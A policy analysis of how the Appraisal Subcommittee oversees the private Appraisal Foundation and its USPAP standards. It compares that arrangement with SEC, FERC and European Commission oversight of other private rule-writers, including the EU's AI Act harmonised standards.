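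The Foundation could clearly manage without the money. In 2023 it spent $1.95 million more than it took in, 6.5 times the 2025 grant, and still ended the year with net assets of $8.77 million. Between 2019 and 2020 the contributions it received fell by about $459,000, but its total revenue rose. The 2025 grant was for one study by the Qualifications Board, so withholding it might have delayed the study but would not have stopped revisions to USPAP. In 2010, contributions made up over a third of the Foundation's revenue. If much of that money was federal, a threat to withhold it would have been more effective then.

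The Subcommittee might get further by offering to pay more of the boards' costs if the Foundation made all of USPAP free to read. Its reserves are about eleven times what the Foundation earned from programme services in 2023. However, Title XI allows grants that "help defray" the boards' costs, which may not allow the Subcommittee to pay all of them. The Foundation would also have to agree, and it might not want to trade income it controls for a grant that the Subcommittee could later cut.

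### What Congress changed in 2026

Congress had a chance to revisit this arrangement in the *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026), which took effect on 11 July 2026 and devotes section 403 to appraisal.

The section lets the Subcommittee adjust the fee that appraisal management companies pay, if its parent council agrees. The Subcommittee could already raise this fee from $25 to as much as $50. The new sentence sets no upper limit, but Congress left the old limit in place, so it is unclear whether the fee can now go above $50. The basic $40 fee for appraisers stays the same.

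The national registry will now include trainee appraisers from states that credential trainees, though no state has to start doing so. To count as credentialed, a trainee must meet the Qualifications Board's minimum criteria. The Subcommittee may also make a new kind of grant to state agencies, colleges and trade schools for training and recruiting appraisers. Recipients must report how they used the money and the results. Congress did not change the clause on grants to the Foundation.

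The section also adds the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Rural Housing Service to the Subcommittee, raising the number of agencies from seven to nine. It also names the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which already had a seat. Both new members back or make home loans, so they have a direct interest in reliable appraisals, but they will have the same limited powers over the Foundation as the existing members.

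The Act will also require appraisers who work on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration to meet USPAP's competency rule before they accept a job. Congress did not specify an edition, so this is probably another case of dynamic incorporation.

Another part of the Act, headed "Oversight and Accountability", requires the housing secretary to testify before Congress every year, which the Foundation's president does not have to do. Section 403 amends several paragraphs of section 3332(a), which lists the Subcommittee's general duties, but the next subsection, a single sentence on monitoring the Foundation, still reads as Congress wrote it in 1989.

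## How well has the oversight worked?

For most of its history the Subcommittee has monitored the Foundation by attending meetings, reading drafts and checking how the Foundation spent its grants. It pressed much harder between 2022 and 2024, during a dispute over racial bias in appraisals. In those years the Foundation made several changes that its critics wanted. The Subcommittee could not order these changes, and other federal agencies and civil rights groups were also pressing for change.

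### The audits of 2003 and 2012

GAO wrote *Regulatory Programs* (2003) at the request of two senators concerned about the arrangement's effectiveness. It surveyed 55 state and territorial appraiser agencies, 54 of which replied, and read the letters the Subcommittee sent to states after its reviews between 1992 and 2002. GAO could not find clear criteria for the Subcommittee's decisions about which states complied. The Subcommittee had judged some states with problems compliant and others noncompliant, and did not always explain why.

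GAO found little fault with how the Subcommittee monitored the Foundation. Subcommittee staff attended all the significant meetings, reviewed every proposed change to USPAP and the qualification criteria, and checked that grants would pay only for work under Title XI. GAO was more concerned that the Foundation might run short of money. Between 1994 and 2003, the Foundation's two boards requested more than $9 million from the Subcommittee, which approved less than $7 million. At the end of 2001, the Subcommittee had a surplus of $3.7 million. GAO recommended that it look for other ways to fund the boards, using the surplus if necessary. The Subcommittee replied that this was not a long-term solution.

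The grant still mattered to the Foundation then. In 2001 it came to $870,373, about 36 percent of the Foundation's revenue.

GAO's other recommendations were that the Subcommittee should:

- judge states by consistent criteria
- look for ways to help states investigate complaints
- work with the housing department and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on referring problem appraisers to the states

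None of them dealt with a complaint from some state officials and course providers about the Foundation itself. The Qualifications Board approved USPAP refresher courses, which had to use its own publications, and it charged a royalty on those publications. The critics called this a conflict of interest. The board answered that anyone could submit an equivalent course and that it had approved four. GAO presented its findings to the Senate in March 2004, in testimony also called *Regulatory Programs* (2004).

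The Dodd-Frank Act ordered another audit after the 2008 financial crisis. GAO's *Real Estate Appraisals* (2012) found that the Subcommittee had defined its compliance categories in 2005 but had left the definitions out of its manuals and its reports to states and Congress. The Subcommittee also has a duty to monitor the bank regulators' appraisal requirements, but GAO found no discussion of them in the minutes of its board meetings from 2003 to 2010. Board members told GAO that monitoring the regulators was hard because their main job was to represent their home agencies and they could not act without those agencies' approval. The same limit would apply if the Subcommittee wanted to confront the Foundation.

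Between 2000 and 2010 the Subcommittee paid the Foundation more than $11 million, about 40 percent of its own spending. Each year it hired an accounting firm to check the grant records. From 2005 to 2010 the firm found no questionable spending, only minor faults, such as a missing signature on payment requests for postage and printing.

The Subcommittee, however, had no written criteria for deciding which of the Foundation's activities a grant could cover. In 2003 its executive director recommended paying some of the Foundation's legal expenses from a complaint to the Foundation's ethics committee. The board refused because the expenses were "not sufficiently Title XI-related". GAO could not tell from the records what criteria the director or the board had used.

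GAO recommended that the Subcommittee define its state grades clearly and write policies for monitoring the regulators and judging the Foundation's grant work. The Subcommittee adopted the grant policy in July 2012, a policy on the regulators that October, and the present five-grade scale for states in June 2013. GAO closed all three recommendations as implemented.

The audits therefore improved the Subcommittee's procedures, although GAO could not compel it to act. Neither audit was designed to test whether the monitoring had changed any of the Foundation's standards or made appraisals more accurate. In 2016 Bunton described the Subcommittee's reviews as "primarily administrative" and said they had found nothing of concern at the Foundation. He wanted more substantive work, but his examples concerned how states and other regulators handled complaints, not the Foundation.

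### The 2022 review of bias

An appraisal that is too low can stop a sale or reduce the amount an owner can borrow. By 2021 Black homeowners were reporting that appraisers had undervalued their homes because of their race. In one case JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $50,000 to a Black woman who had complained to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) about a low appraisal. The bank also agreed to revise its process for challenging appraisals.

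On 14 May 2021 the Subcommittee approved an independent review of whether USPAP, the qualification criteria or the required training encouraged bias. An association of licensing bodies managed the work and hired a group led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (2022), a civil rights organisation. The authors thanked the Foundation for responding to every request and stated that their views were not the Subcommittee's official position.

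The Alliance concluded that the appraisal industry had been relatively closed and self-regulated. It wanted USPAP to state clearly that discrimination was illegal, and it wanted the Qualifications Board to require fair housing training at every stage of an appraiser's career. It also objected to the experience requirement because trainees have to find an established appraiser willing to supervise them, which the Alliance believed kept people of colour out of the profession.

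Other recommendations would have changed who controlled the Foundation. The Alliance wanted to end the rule that most trustees must be appraisers, and to stop donations from giving organisations the right to appoint trustees. It proposed that industry groups and civil rights or consumer groups appoint equal numbers of trustees, and that consumer and civil rights advocates hold at least a third of the seats on each board. It also wanted the full text of USPAP and its Advisory Opinions to be free.

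The Alliance campaigns against housing discrimination, and one of the law firms in the group has represented victims of appraisal discrimination, so the authors were not neutral. But another firm works for valuation businesses, and several of the recommendations rest on facts that anyone can check, such as the Foundation's rules for appointing trustees.

Federal agencies also wrote to the Foundation about its guidance on discrimination. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Feds Scold Appraisal Regulator Over Weak Anti-Bias Guidance*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) worried that some appraisers might not know federal law bans discrimination, and urged the Foundation to explain the law clearly. The Foundation called the Alliance's report "sobering" and promised to work with the agencies and others on it.

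### New wording in USPAP

The Appraisal Standards Board was already working on the next edition of USPAP. By September 2022 it had reached a third draft, which added nondiscrimination language to the Ethics Rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil rights and consumer groups sent their comments in *USPAP Third Exposure Draft* (2022), using the same procedure as any other member of the public.

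The 2024 edition of USPAP contains a new nondiscrimination section, which the board drafted with advice from Relman Colfax, a fair housing law firm. The section bars appraisers from acting with bias and requires them to follow the fair housing laws. Those laws already applied to appraisers, but a state appraiser board that finds discrimination can now charge the appraiser with breaking an explicit USPAP rule.

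In June 2023 the Qualifications Board made fair housing education compulsory for new and existing appraisers from 1 January 2026.

No federal body had the power to demand either change. The Subcommittee paid for the review and commented on the education requirement, and the other agencies added public criticism. The Foundation had begun its own diversity programme in 2020, before the Subcommittee commissioned the review. It also had a legal reason to act, because HUD had been investigating it since December 2021. It probably would have done something about bias anyway, but the new rules closely follow the Alliance's recommendations, which suggests that the review influenced them.

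### The hearings

The Subcommittee and the Foundation were on poor terms by then. The Foundation had stopped applying for the Subcommittee's grants after 2020, and Subcommittee staff had lost access to the Foundation's closed sessions, including those in which it considered applicants for its boards. Foundation witnesses told the Subcommittee that its own staff had unexpectedly decided to stop attending. According to Chopra, Bunton later conceded that the Foundation had written to the Subcommittee because it was "concerned about the conduct" of some observers.

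Zixta Martinez of the CFPB became the Subcommittee's chair on 1 April 2022. Her account of the next three years, the CFPB's *Strengthening Appraisal Oversight* (2025), lists 13 letters from the Subcommittee and its staff to the Foundation, on subjects including ethics, governance and barriers to entering the profession. Martinez wrote three more herself in 2023 about the Foundation's governance.

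The Subcommittee also held four public hearings between January 2023 and February 2024, using a power that Martinez described as dormant. Paul and Tenisha Tate-Austin, a couple from California, testified that they had to hide who they were to get a fair appraisal. The chairs of the Foundation's two boards testified in May 2023, and Bunton appeared at the last hearing. The Subcommittee also received 150 written comments.

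The hearings brought out details about the Foundation that the Subcommittee's earlier reports had not emphasized. The chair of the Standards Board mentioned that her husband worked for a company that did business in the field. The Subcommittee later learned that a member of the Qualifications Board worked for the same company, which sold appraiser education. Bunton replied that the member could stay out of decisions about the curriculum. Chopra pointed out that the board's conflict-of-interest policy did not mention stepping aside, but did forbid jobs that created even the appearance of a conflict. He also noted that the ethics standards for federal executive staff ran to 77 pages, while each of the Foundation's conflict-of-interest policies was under two. Length is a crude measure, but the federal rules also covered matters that the Foundation's did not, such as the financial interests of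 an official's spouse.

On 12 December 2023, after the Subcommittee had begun its hearings and Martinez had written her letters, the trustees voted to stop letting paying sponsors appoint trustees directly. Until then, sponsors had chosen about half of the trustees. The trustees also set a goal of including consumer, civil rights and fair housing advocates.

Chopra considered the change largely cosmetic. The Foundation had replaced its "sponsors" with "partners", which could nominate trustees but not appoint them, and 11 of the 12 partners were former sponsors. The Foundation said it intended to fill nine or ten trustee seats with partners' nominees. Members of partner organisations could also put themselves forward for the seats reserved for the public interest. The existing trustees would still make the final choice. The change was real in that an organisation could no longer secure a seat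 simply by paying, but it did not guarantee that different people would be chosen.

The Subcommittee had even less influence over who would succeed Bunton, the only president the Foundation had ever had. Subcommittee members and staff told the Foundation's recruitment consultant that the search should include outside candidates. According to Chopra, the Foundation did not respond to this advice and gave the Subcommittee no part in reviewing candidates. Bunton testified that he had stayed out of the process, then admitted under further questioning that he had suggested possible successors.

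The Foundation began inviting the Subcommittee's staff back to the closed sessions, and on 20 November 2024 the Subcommittee unanimously revised its monitoring policy so that staff would plan to attend. The Foundation also applied for and received a grant in 2024, its first since 2020.

Martinez had reason to present these events as results of her work, and her account shows only that they followed the letters and hearings. Still, the hearings probably helped bring them about, because the trustees could ignore a private letter more easily than public questions about who was paying for seats on their board. The Subcommittee contributed publicity by using its legal power to hold hearings, but the Foundation chose what to change, and its staff decided when to invite the observers back.

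### The housing department's settlement

HUD holds one seat on the Subcommittee, but its power here came from enforcing the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and related services. According to the National Association of Realtors' *HUD Ends Investigation of The Appraisal Foundation with Agreement*, Marcia Fudge, then the housing secretary, filed a complaint alleging that the Foundation's training and qualification requirements kept people of colour out of the profession.

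Investigators opened the case on 3 December 2021. They examined whether the requirements for education, experience and a supervisor had a *disparate impact*, meaning that apparently neutral rules put one racial group at an unjustified disadvantage. HUD's *Conciliation Agreement* (2024) ended the investigation on 10 July 2024 and was to run until 9 July 2027. HUD made no findings, and the Foundation denied breaking the law. It agreed to:

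- put at least $1.22 million into scholarships over three years, from its own funds or other people's
- urge the remaining states to give full credit for simulated training in place of supervised experience
- give its staff and the members of the Qualifications Board four hours of fair housing training
- report to HUD every year on the scholarships and on the advice it received from civil rights and consumer groups
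- ask the Qualifications Board to consider changes to the simulated training, such as a fair housing course for mentors

The simulated training is the Practical Applications of Real Estate Appraisal programme, which lets a trainee gain experience without finding a supervisor. The Foundation had created it before the settlement, and 48 states had by then approved it as an alternative in some form. The Foundation could count spending and activities it had already planned towards its obligations, so it is hard to tell how much the settlement added.

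The settlement required the Foundation only to ask the Qualifications Board to consider policy changes, which the board was free to reject. HUD overstated this when it announced that the settlement "requires policy changes". HUD therefore left the decision about qualifications to the private board, even though it had a legal case against the Foundation.

Even so, HUD obtained written commitments with amounts and deadlines, which the Subcommittee had no power to demand. The Foundation committed $560,000 to scholarships in each of the first two years, nearly twice the Subcommittee's 2025 grant to the Foundation. The Foundation said it settled partly to save money for the profession. Organizations often settle for that reason when an agency can bring a case, whether or not the agency's complaint is sound.

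### Does independence protect appraisers?

Distance from government may protect appraisers from political pressure. Officials often have an interest in property values, since higher appraisals let people borrow more and lower ones can slow a boom. Officials who controlled USPAP could be tempted to adjust the method to get the values they wanted. The bank regulators, who supply most of the Subcommittee's members, also have reasons to make lending easier. Bunton complained in 2016 that the regulators had weakened Title XI by creating exemptions and raising the dollar threshold.

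Bunton also stressed pressure from industry in his testimony. There were about 80,000 licensed and certified appraisers, compared with two million real estate agents and two million bank employees. He wanted a "small yet effective federal footprint" to protect appraisers from these larger groups. The Foundation therefore argued for limited government involvement, with private experts writing the standards and a federal body helping to keep appraisers independent.

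Chopra objected that a body with this much power "is neither accountable to the public nor subject to competitive market forces". The trustees decide how to choose new trustees, and they also appoint the people who write the rules. Homeowners cannot vote the trustees out, and appraisers who dislike the rules have no other standard-setter to switch to.

Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different things. Protecting valuation methods from politicians is a reason to let the Standards Board make the final decision on USPAP, but not to keep federal observers out of meetings, let sponsors buy the right to appoint trustees, or have weak conflict-of-interest rules. The Foundation ended the first two practices without giving government officials control over how appraisers value a house.

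Giving an overseer approval power would also carry a risk. The overseer might have insisted on the nondiscrimination text in 2022, and later officials might have insisted on removing it. The Foundation's independence slowed the reforms that federal officials wanted, but it could also protect those reforms from successors who opposed them.

### The Subcommittee since 2025

The Subcommittee lost many of the people behind its campaign soon after revising its monitoring policy. Jim Park, its executive director for more than 15 years, left on 1 January 2025. At the end of the year, Martinez's former CFPB seat was vacant, and the Federal Reserve, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the National Credit Union Administration were represented by new members. Only three of the seven seats still had the same member as when the Subcommittee revised the policy.

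Luke Brown of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation served as acting chair in 2025 and was appointed chair on 26 March 2026 for a two-year term. At the end of 2025 the executive director was still only acting, and the vacant posts included financial manager and the position of an analyst who had retired after more than 30 years. A new committee was checking that the agency's hiring matched the administration's priorities as well as the agency's needs.

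In its report for 2025, the Appraisal Subcommittee described its oversight of the Foundation as attending public meetings, commenting on proposals and holding informal discussions. It continued its dialogue with the trustees "in accordance with past practices". It did not mention attending closed sessions, although the November 2024 policy had called for that. It listed three regular public meetings of its own and seven closed ones, but no hearings.

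This may partly reflect better relations. The Foundation was accepting grants again, and after the changes of 2023 and 2024 the Subcommittee had fewer reasons to confront it publicly. But the trustees still chose their successors and the Foundation still sold USPAP, so the main structural complaints remained.

At least one appraiser wanted to end the Foundation's role. In *The Uniform Standard Appraisal Delusion*, Dawson (2026) asked the Federal Reserve and Congress to move standard-setting to the Subcommittee and create a single national licence. Dawson leads a rival organisation, the 10,000 Appraisers Foundation, and proposed that it lead the profession.

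His main evidence was a "90% failure rate" from a study by the Federal Housing Finance Agency. By his account, the agency found that only about 10 percent of appraisals adjusted the prices of comparable sales for later market changes. The other 90 percent were not necessarily failures, because an appraiser has no need to adjust if prices have not moved. The study still raises a serious concern about appraisal practice. Dawson reported that missing adjustments accounted for up to 67 percent of the bias towards low appraisals in Black neighbourhoods.

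Moving the standards to the Subcommittee would make public officials responsible for them. It would also hand them to a small agency whose board members come mostly from the agencies that regulate the lenders ordering appraisals. Those regulators would then control both the standards and which loans they apply to.

Despite the shortage of staff, Subcommittee staff visited 28 states in 2025 as part of the regular cycle of reviews. The Subcommittee has no such schedule for the Foundation. Its members can hold four hearings in 13 months, as they did under Martinez, or rely on informal conversations, and either approach satisfies the duty to "monitor and review". The 2024 policy on closed sessions was meant to make closer scrutiny routine, but a new majority can change it with one vote, and Title XI does not require the Foundation to let the observers in.

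## How do governments supervise other private rule-writers?

Private bodies also write the rules for American accountants, auditors, stockbrokers and electricity companies, and the technical standards for AI in Europe. In all five cases, the public overseer has more power over the private body than the Subcommittee has over the Foundation. It can at least overrule the body or deny its text legal force.

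### Accounting standards

The organization most like the Appraisal Foundation is the Financial Accounting Foundation, another private non-profit whose trustees appoint an expert board, the Financial Accounting Standards Board ("the accounting board"). The accounting board writes the rules American public companies follow in their financial statements, such as when a company may count a sale as revenue. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, oversees the accounting board.

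The relationship goes back to the 1930s. The new SEC had legal authority to set accounting standards but lacked the resources, so it relied on the accounting profession for most of the work, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*.

As with USPAP, no public official votes on a new accounting standard before it takes effect. But the SEC can write its own standard if it dislikes the one from the Financial Accounting Standards Board. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, expressly preserves that authority.

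The SEC also decides whose accounting standards count. Under the U.S. Code section *Special powers of Commission*, it "may recognize" a private body's accounting principles as "generally accepted" if the body meets certain conditions. Most of the body's trustees must have no ties to an accounting firm while they serve, and must have had none in the two years before. The body must also consider the need to keep its standards current, and the SEC must find it capable of improving financial reporting.

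These conditions do not name the accounting board. If the SEC lost confidence in the board, it could recognise another body or write the standards itself, but the Subcommittee can do neither. *The SEC's Ultra Vires Recognition of the FASB* (Huber, 2015) argued that the SEC had exceeded its legal powers when it recognised the board, but the SEC continues to rely on the board.

The SEC's policy statement on the board describes seven full-time members, who usually serve five years and can serve one more term. The trustees choose them. Public companies fund the board through a compulsory annual fee, which the SEC reviews. Because the board does not depend on selling its standards, it can let anyone read them free online. The Foundation could do the same with USPAP if it had a similar source of income.

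The SEC used its reserve power in a dispute over how to account for dry oil wells. Many wells are dry, and in December 1977 the accounting board required companies to record the cost of each one as an expense immediately. Many smaller companies had been spreading that cost over the years in which their successful wells produced oil, which made their profits look steadier. They complained that the rule would make it harder to raise money, and the Justice Department worried about its effect on competition.

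In August 1978 the SEC announced that companies could use either method. It reasoned that neither gave investors enough information about the value of the oil a company had found. The accounting board suspended its requirement six months later, and companies still use both methods.

This hurt investors, because two companies that drill identical dry wells can still report different profits. The SEC may also have given too much weight to the industry's complaints. But the smaller companies, unlike appraisers, had a public official to appeal to.

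### Auditing standards

Auditors check companies' financial statements. At a 1933 Senate hearing, Senator Barkley asked an accountant named Carter who audited the auditors. Carter replied, "Our conscience," in an exchange that the SEC Historical Society reproduces. For almost 70 years after that, the profession wrote its own auditing standards and organised reviews of its own firms.

Congress ended this in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board ("the audit board"). Like the Foundation, it is legally a private non-profit corporation, but it does far more. Under the U.S. Code, it registers the firms that audit public companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and can punish them.

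The SEC controls almost every part of the audit board. It appoints the five members, after consulting the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve, and it approves the annual budget. Under the U.S. Code's *Commission oversight of the Board*, the SEC must approve the audit board's rules before they take effect. The SEC can also delete parts of an existing rule or add to it. If an audit firm appeals a penalty, the SEC can cancel, reduce or increase it.

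The U.S. Code also allows the SEC to censure the audit board or limit its activities if the board, without good reason, fails to enforce its standards. The Code's *Establishment; administrative provisions* lets the SEC remove a member "for good cause shown", but the Supreme Court struck down that limit in 2010, so the SEC can now remove members for any reason.

The SEC used this power in June 2021, when it removed the chair, William Duhnke, and announced that it would look for candidates for all five seats. Two of its commissioners objected that the decision set a troubling precedent. The Subcommittee has no comparable power over the Foundation's leaders.

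A change of government can also stop a rule without a formal rejection. In November 2024 the audit board adopted a rule requiring large audit firms to publish figures such as staff turnover and workload, and sent it to the SEC for approval. The SEC's leadership changed in January 2025, and the audit board withdrew the rule in February, before the SEC had voted on it.

Elected officials choose the SEC's commissioners, who choose the audit board. This gives the board the accountability that Chopra found missing at the Foundation. Bunton's worry about political pressure also applies here, because the next administration may overturn a rule it dislikes and remove the expert who wrote it.

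### Rules for stockbrokers

In 2002, Congress based the audit board's rule-making procedure on an existing one. It told the SEC to review the board's rules "as fully as if the Board were" a registered securities association, with some exceptions. The only such association is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates more than 3,000 firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. FINRA is a *self-regulatory organisation*, an industry-funded private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry under government oversight.

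FINRA must file each proposed rule change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC then has 45 days to approve the change, reject it or open a fuller review, and can extend this to 90 days. That review must end within 240 days of publication. If the SEC misses its deadline, the change counts as approved. Fee changes and some administrative rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

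Under this procedure, an investor or a small firm that fails to persuade FINRA can repeat the argument to a public agency before the rule takes effect. The deadlines stop the agency from blocking a rule by ignoring it. They could also lead an overseer with too few staff to approve rules it had not properly read.

The SEC can rewrite FINRA's existing rules too, after giving the public notice and a chance to comment. (Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission a similar power over a private horse-racing authority in 2022.) The SEC seldom needs to, because FINRA knows it must get the SEC's approval and can revise or withdraw a proposal the SEC seems unlikely to approve.

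The SEC has less control over FINRA as an organisation than over the audit board. Member firms elect some of FINRA's governors, and FINRA's board appoints others, including the public governors, who have no ties to the industry. FINRA sets its own budget and raises most of its money from the firms it regulates. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can reduce or cancel the penalty but cannot increase it.

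The SEC's most serious confrontation with this organisation came in 1996, when it was still called the National Association of Securities Dealers. Dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz published evidence that dealers in many large stocks almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at their customers' expense.

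The SEC investigated and concluded that the association had let the dealers influence it too much and had failed to enforce its own rules against them. It censured the association, which agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on enforcement and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its boards.

The Subcommittee could not impose anything like this on the Foundation. But even an overseer that approves all of a private regulator's rules can miss what the regulator does with them. The SEC had been approving the association's rules for years while the dealers avoided odd eighths, and two outsiders exposed the practice using a data set.

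### Reliability standards for the electricity grid

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit, already had standards for preventing such failures, but companies did not have to follow them. In 2005 Congress made reliability standards mandatory and put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in charge of approving them.

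NERC drafts a standard with industry experts and puts it to a ballot of electricity companies, large customers and other interested groups. NERC's trustees then adopt it and send it to FERC. Under the U.S. Code (2014), a standard takes effect "upon approval by the Commission". If FERC disapproves of any part, it must return the standard to NERC for more work rather than rewrite the text itself.

FERC can, however, order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem. In April 2013 gunmen fired on an electricity substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security. NERC submitted one in May, and FERC approved it that November. NERC's ordinary process often takes years, so this case shows that a private body can work much faster when its overseer sets a deadline.

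FERC can also approve a standard while requiring NERC to improve it. In its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP–012–2 and Directing Modification* (2024), FERC approved a standard on preparing power stations for severe cold, which NERC had submitted that February. The standard let power station owners declare that they could not reasonably take certain precautions. FERC found the criteria for these declarations too vague and told NERC to make them objective. Companies had to follow the approved version while NERC revised it. FERC approved the revised version in September 2025.

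Electricity companies vote on the standards that bind them, and in 2010 FERC objected that a failed ballot could block a standard it had demanded. NERC changed its procedures so that its trustees could step in. Unlike the Foundation's trustees, NERC needs government consent for changes of this kind. In October 2011, for example, FERC accepted a set of amendments to NERC's rules of procedure only on conditions (Energy Bar Association, 2023).

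FERC approves NERC's budget each year and can review its penalties, but representatives of NERC's members elect its trustees. FERC must also give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise when it judges a standard, except on competition, where it "shall not defer" to NERC. Engineers at large utilities may know best how to keep a grid running, but they also have an interest in rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Title XI has no equivalent clause on competition.

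### How the EU gives legal effect to AI standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. The requirements are general, and private standards bodies write the technical detail in *harmonised standards*, which are European standards they draft at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the AI standards through a joint committee of experts.

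The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It requires a progress report every three months. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request, but they accepted this one.

European Commission officials observe the experts' work as they write the standards. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as observers on the joint committee. The observers explain the law and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote and do not write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

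Unlike the Subcommittee, the European Commission decides whether the finished standard will have legal effect, so the experts have a strong reason to listen to the Commission's observers.

When a standard is ready, officials compare it with the AI Act and the original request. Their checklist includes whether other people could reproduce the tests and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. If the standard passes, the European Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission says it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. It can refuse to publish the reference, and Article 41 of the Act also allows it to write its own "common specifications" as a substitute.

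Governments and the European Parliament get another chance to object after publication. The European Commission must then decide whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

#### What compliance presumes

A company that follows a published harmonised standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. A company may comply another way, but it must then show that its method satisfies the Act. Appraisers have no such choice for federally related transactions and must follow USPAP.

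Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and follows the standard on quality management. An inspector who thinks the company's internal controls are inadequate would have to prove that they breach the Act. The presumption would not extend to the accuracy of the rankings or the quality of the data behind them, because other parts of the Act cover those.

#### Missed deadlines and the postponement of 2026

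In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write AI standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. They had reported significant delays in September 2024, but the Commission's new request of June 2025 gave them only ten weeks, until 31 August, and they missed that deadline too.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted measures that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called "exceptional". A small group of experts already working on the standards would finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

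That was too late for the original timetable, under which most high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. On 8 July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The regulation cites the late standards as one reason for the delay, along with missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities.

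The European Commission could refuse a bad standard, but it could not make CEN and CENELEC finish a good one on time. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it did not plan to write common specifications, though it might issue guidance. So when the private drafts were late, lawmakers postponed the public deadline. FERC got a better result with its 90-day order, but it was asking for one standard from an organisation that already specialised in the subject. The EU wanted standards on ten subjects in a new field, from experts who had to reach consensus.

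The first AI standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to develop and check its products. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the European Commission published its reference on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the case when it says "This standard changes everything," because the standard deals with how a company organises its work, and the duty it helps companies meet does not apply until December 2027.

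The other AI standards were still in development in October 2026, according to that month's update of the European Parliament research briefing *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission had not yet asked for any standards on general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models. Developers of those models can follow a voluntary code of practice instead, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

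#### Who is in the room

The European process is less open than the Foundation's in one important way, because outsiders cannot easily find out who employs the experts writing the EU's AI standards. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations. The Commission answered that it had no documents showing them. The online platform the experts use lists only the national standards body that appointed each one.

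Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The European Commission pointed to a survey by the joint committee, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants. The survey does not settle whether large companies dominated, since a large company can send several well-prepared people to every meeting while a charity may send one. The EU partly addresses this imbalance by giving the European consumer group for standardisation an average of €1.37 million a year, and the trade union confederation €366,000, for their work on standards of all kinds.

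The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that the inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. Two days later, the office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, still wanted more openness.

The public has a stronger right to see the finished text. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. Public.Resource.Org, which also fought ASTM in court in Washington, brought the case. The European Commission accepts that the ruling applies to AI standards once it has published their references, but not to drafts or minutes.

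### From watching to rewriting

The table ranks the six arrangements by the overseer's power over the text of a rule, starting with the weakest. In all six the private body normally drafts the rule, although FERC can order one and the European Commission has to request a harmonised standard. The ranking would change if it measured control over people or money. FERC, for example, approves NERC's budget, while the SEC does not approve FINRA's.

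| Private rule-writer and overseer | Overseer's power over a rule | Who decides whether it takes effect | Who may change it | Who picks the board | Who approves the budget | Who reviews penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal Foundation; Appraisal Subcommittee | May watch and comment | Foundation's boards | Foundation's boards | Foundation's trustees | Foundation's trustees | State procedures and courts; the Foundation does not penalise appraisers |
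| Accounting board; SEC | May overrule afterwards | Accounting board | Accounting board, or the SEC through its own standard | Trustees of its parent foundation | Its parent foundation; the SEC reviews the fee | SEC and courts; the accounting board imposes none |
| CEN and CENELEC; European Commission | Must approve for legal effect, may write a substitute | European Commission, for legal effect | CEN and CENELEC | Their member bodies | Their member bodies | National authorities and courts; CEN and CENELEC impose none |
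| NERC; FERC | Must approve, may order a new rule or changes | FERC | NERC, if necessary on FERC's orders | Representatives of NERC's members | FERC | FERC |
| FINRA; SEC | Must approve most rules, may rewrite | SEC | FINRA with approval, or the SEC | Member firms and FINRA's board | FINRA's board | SEC |
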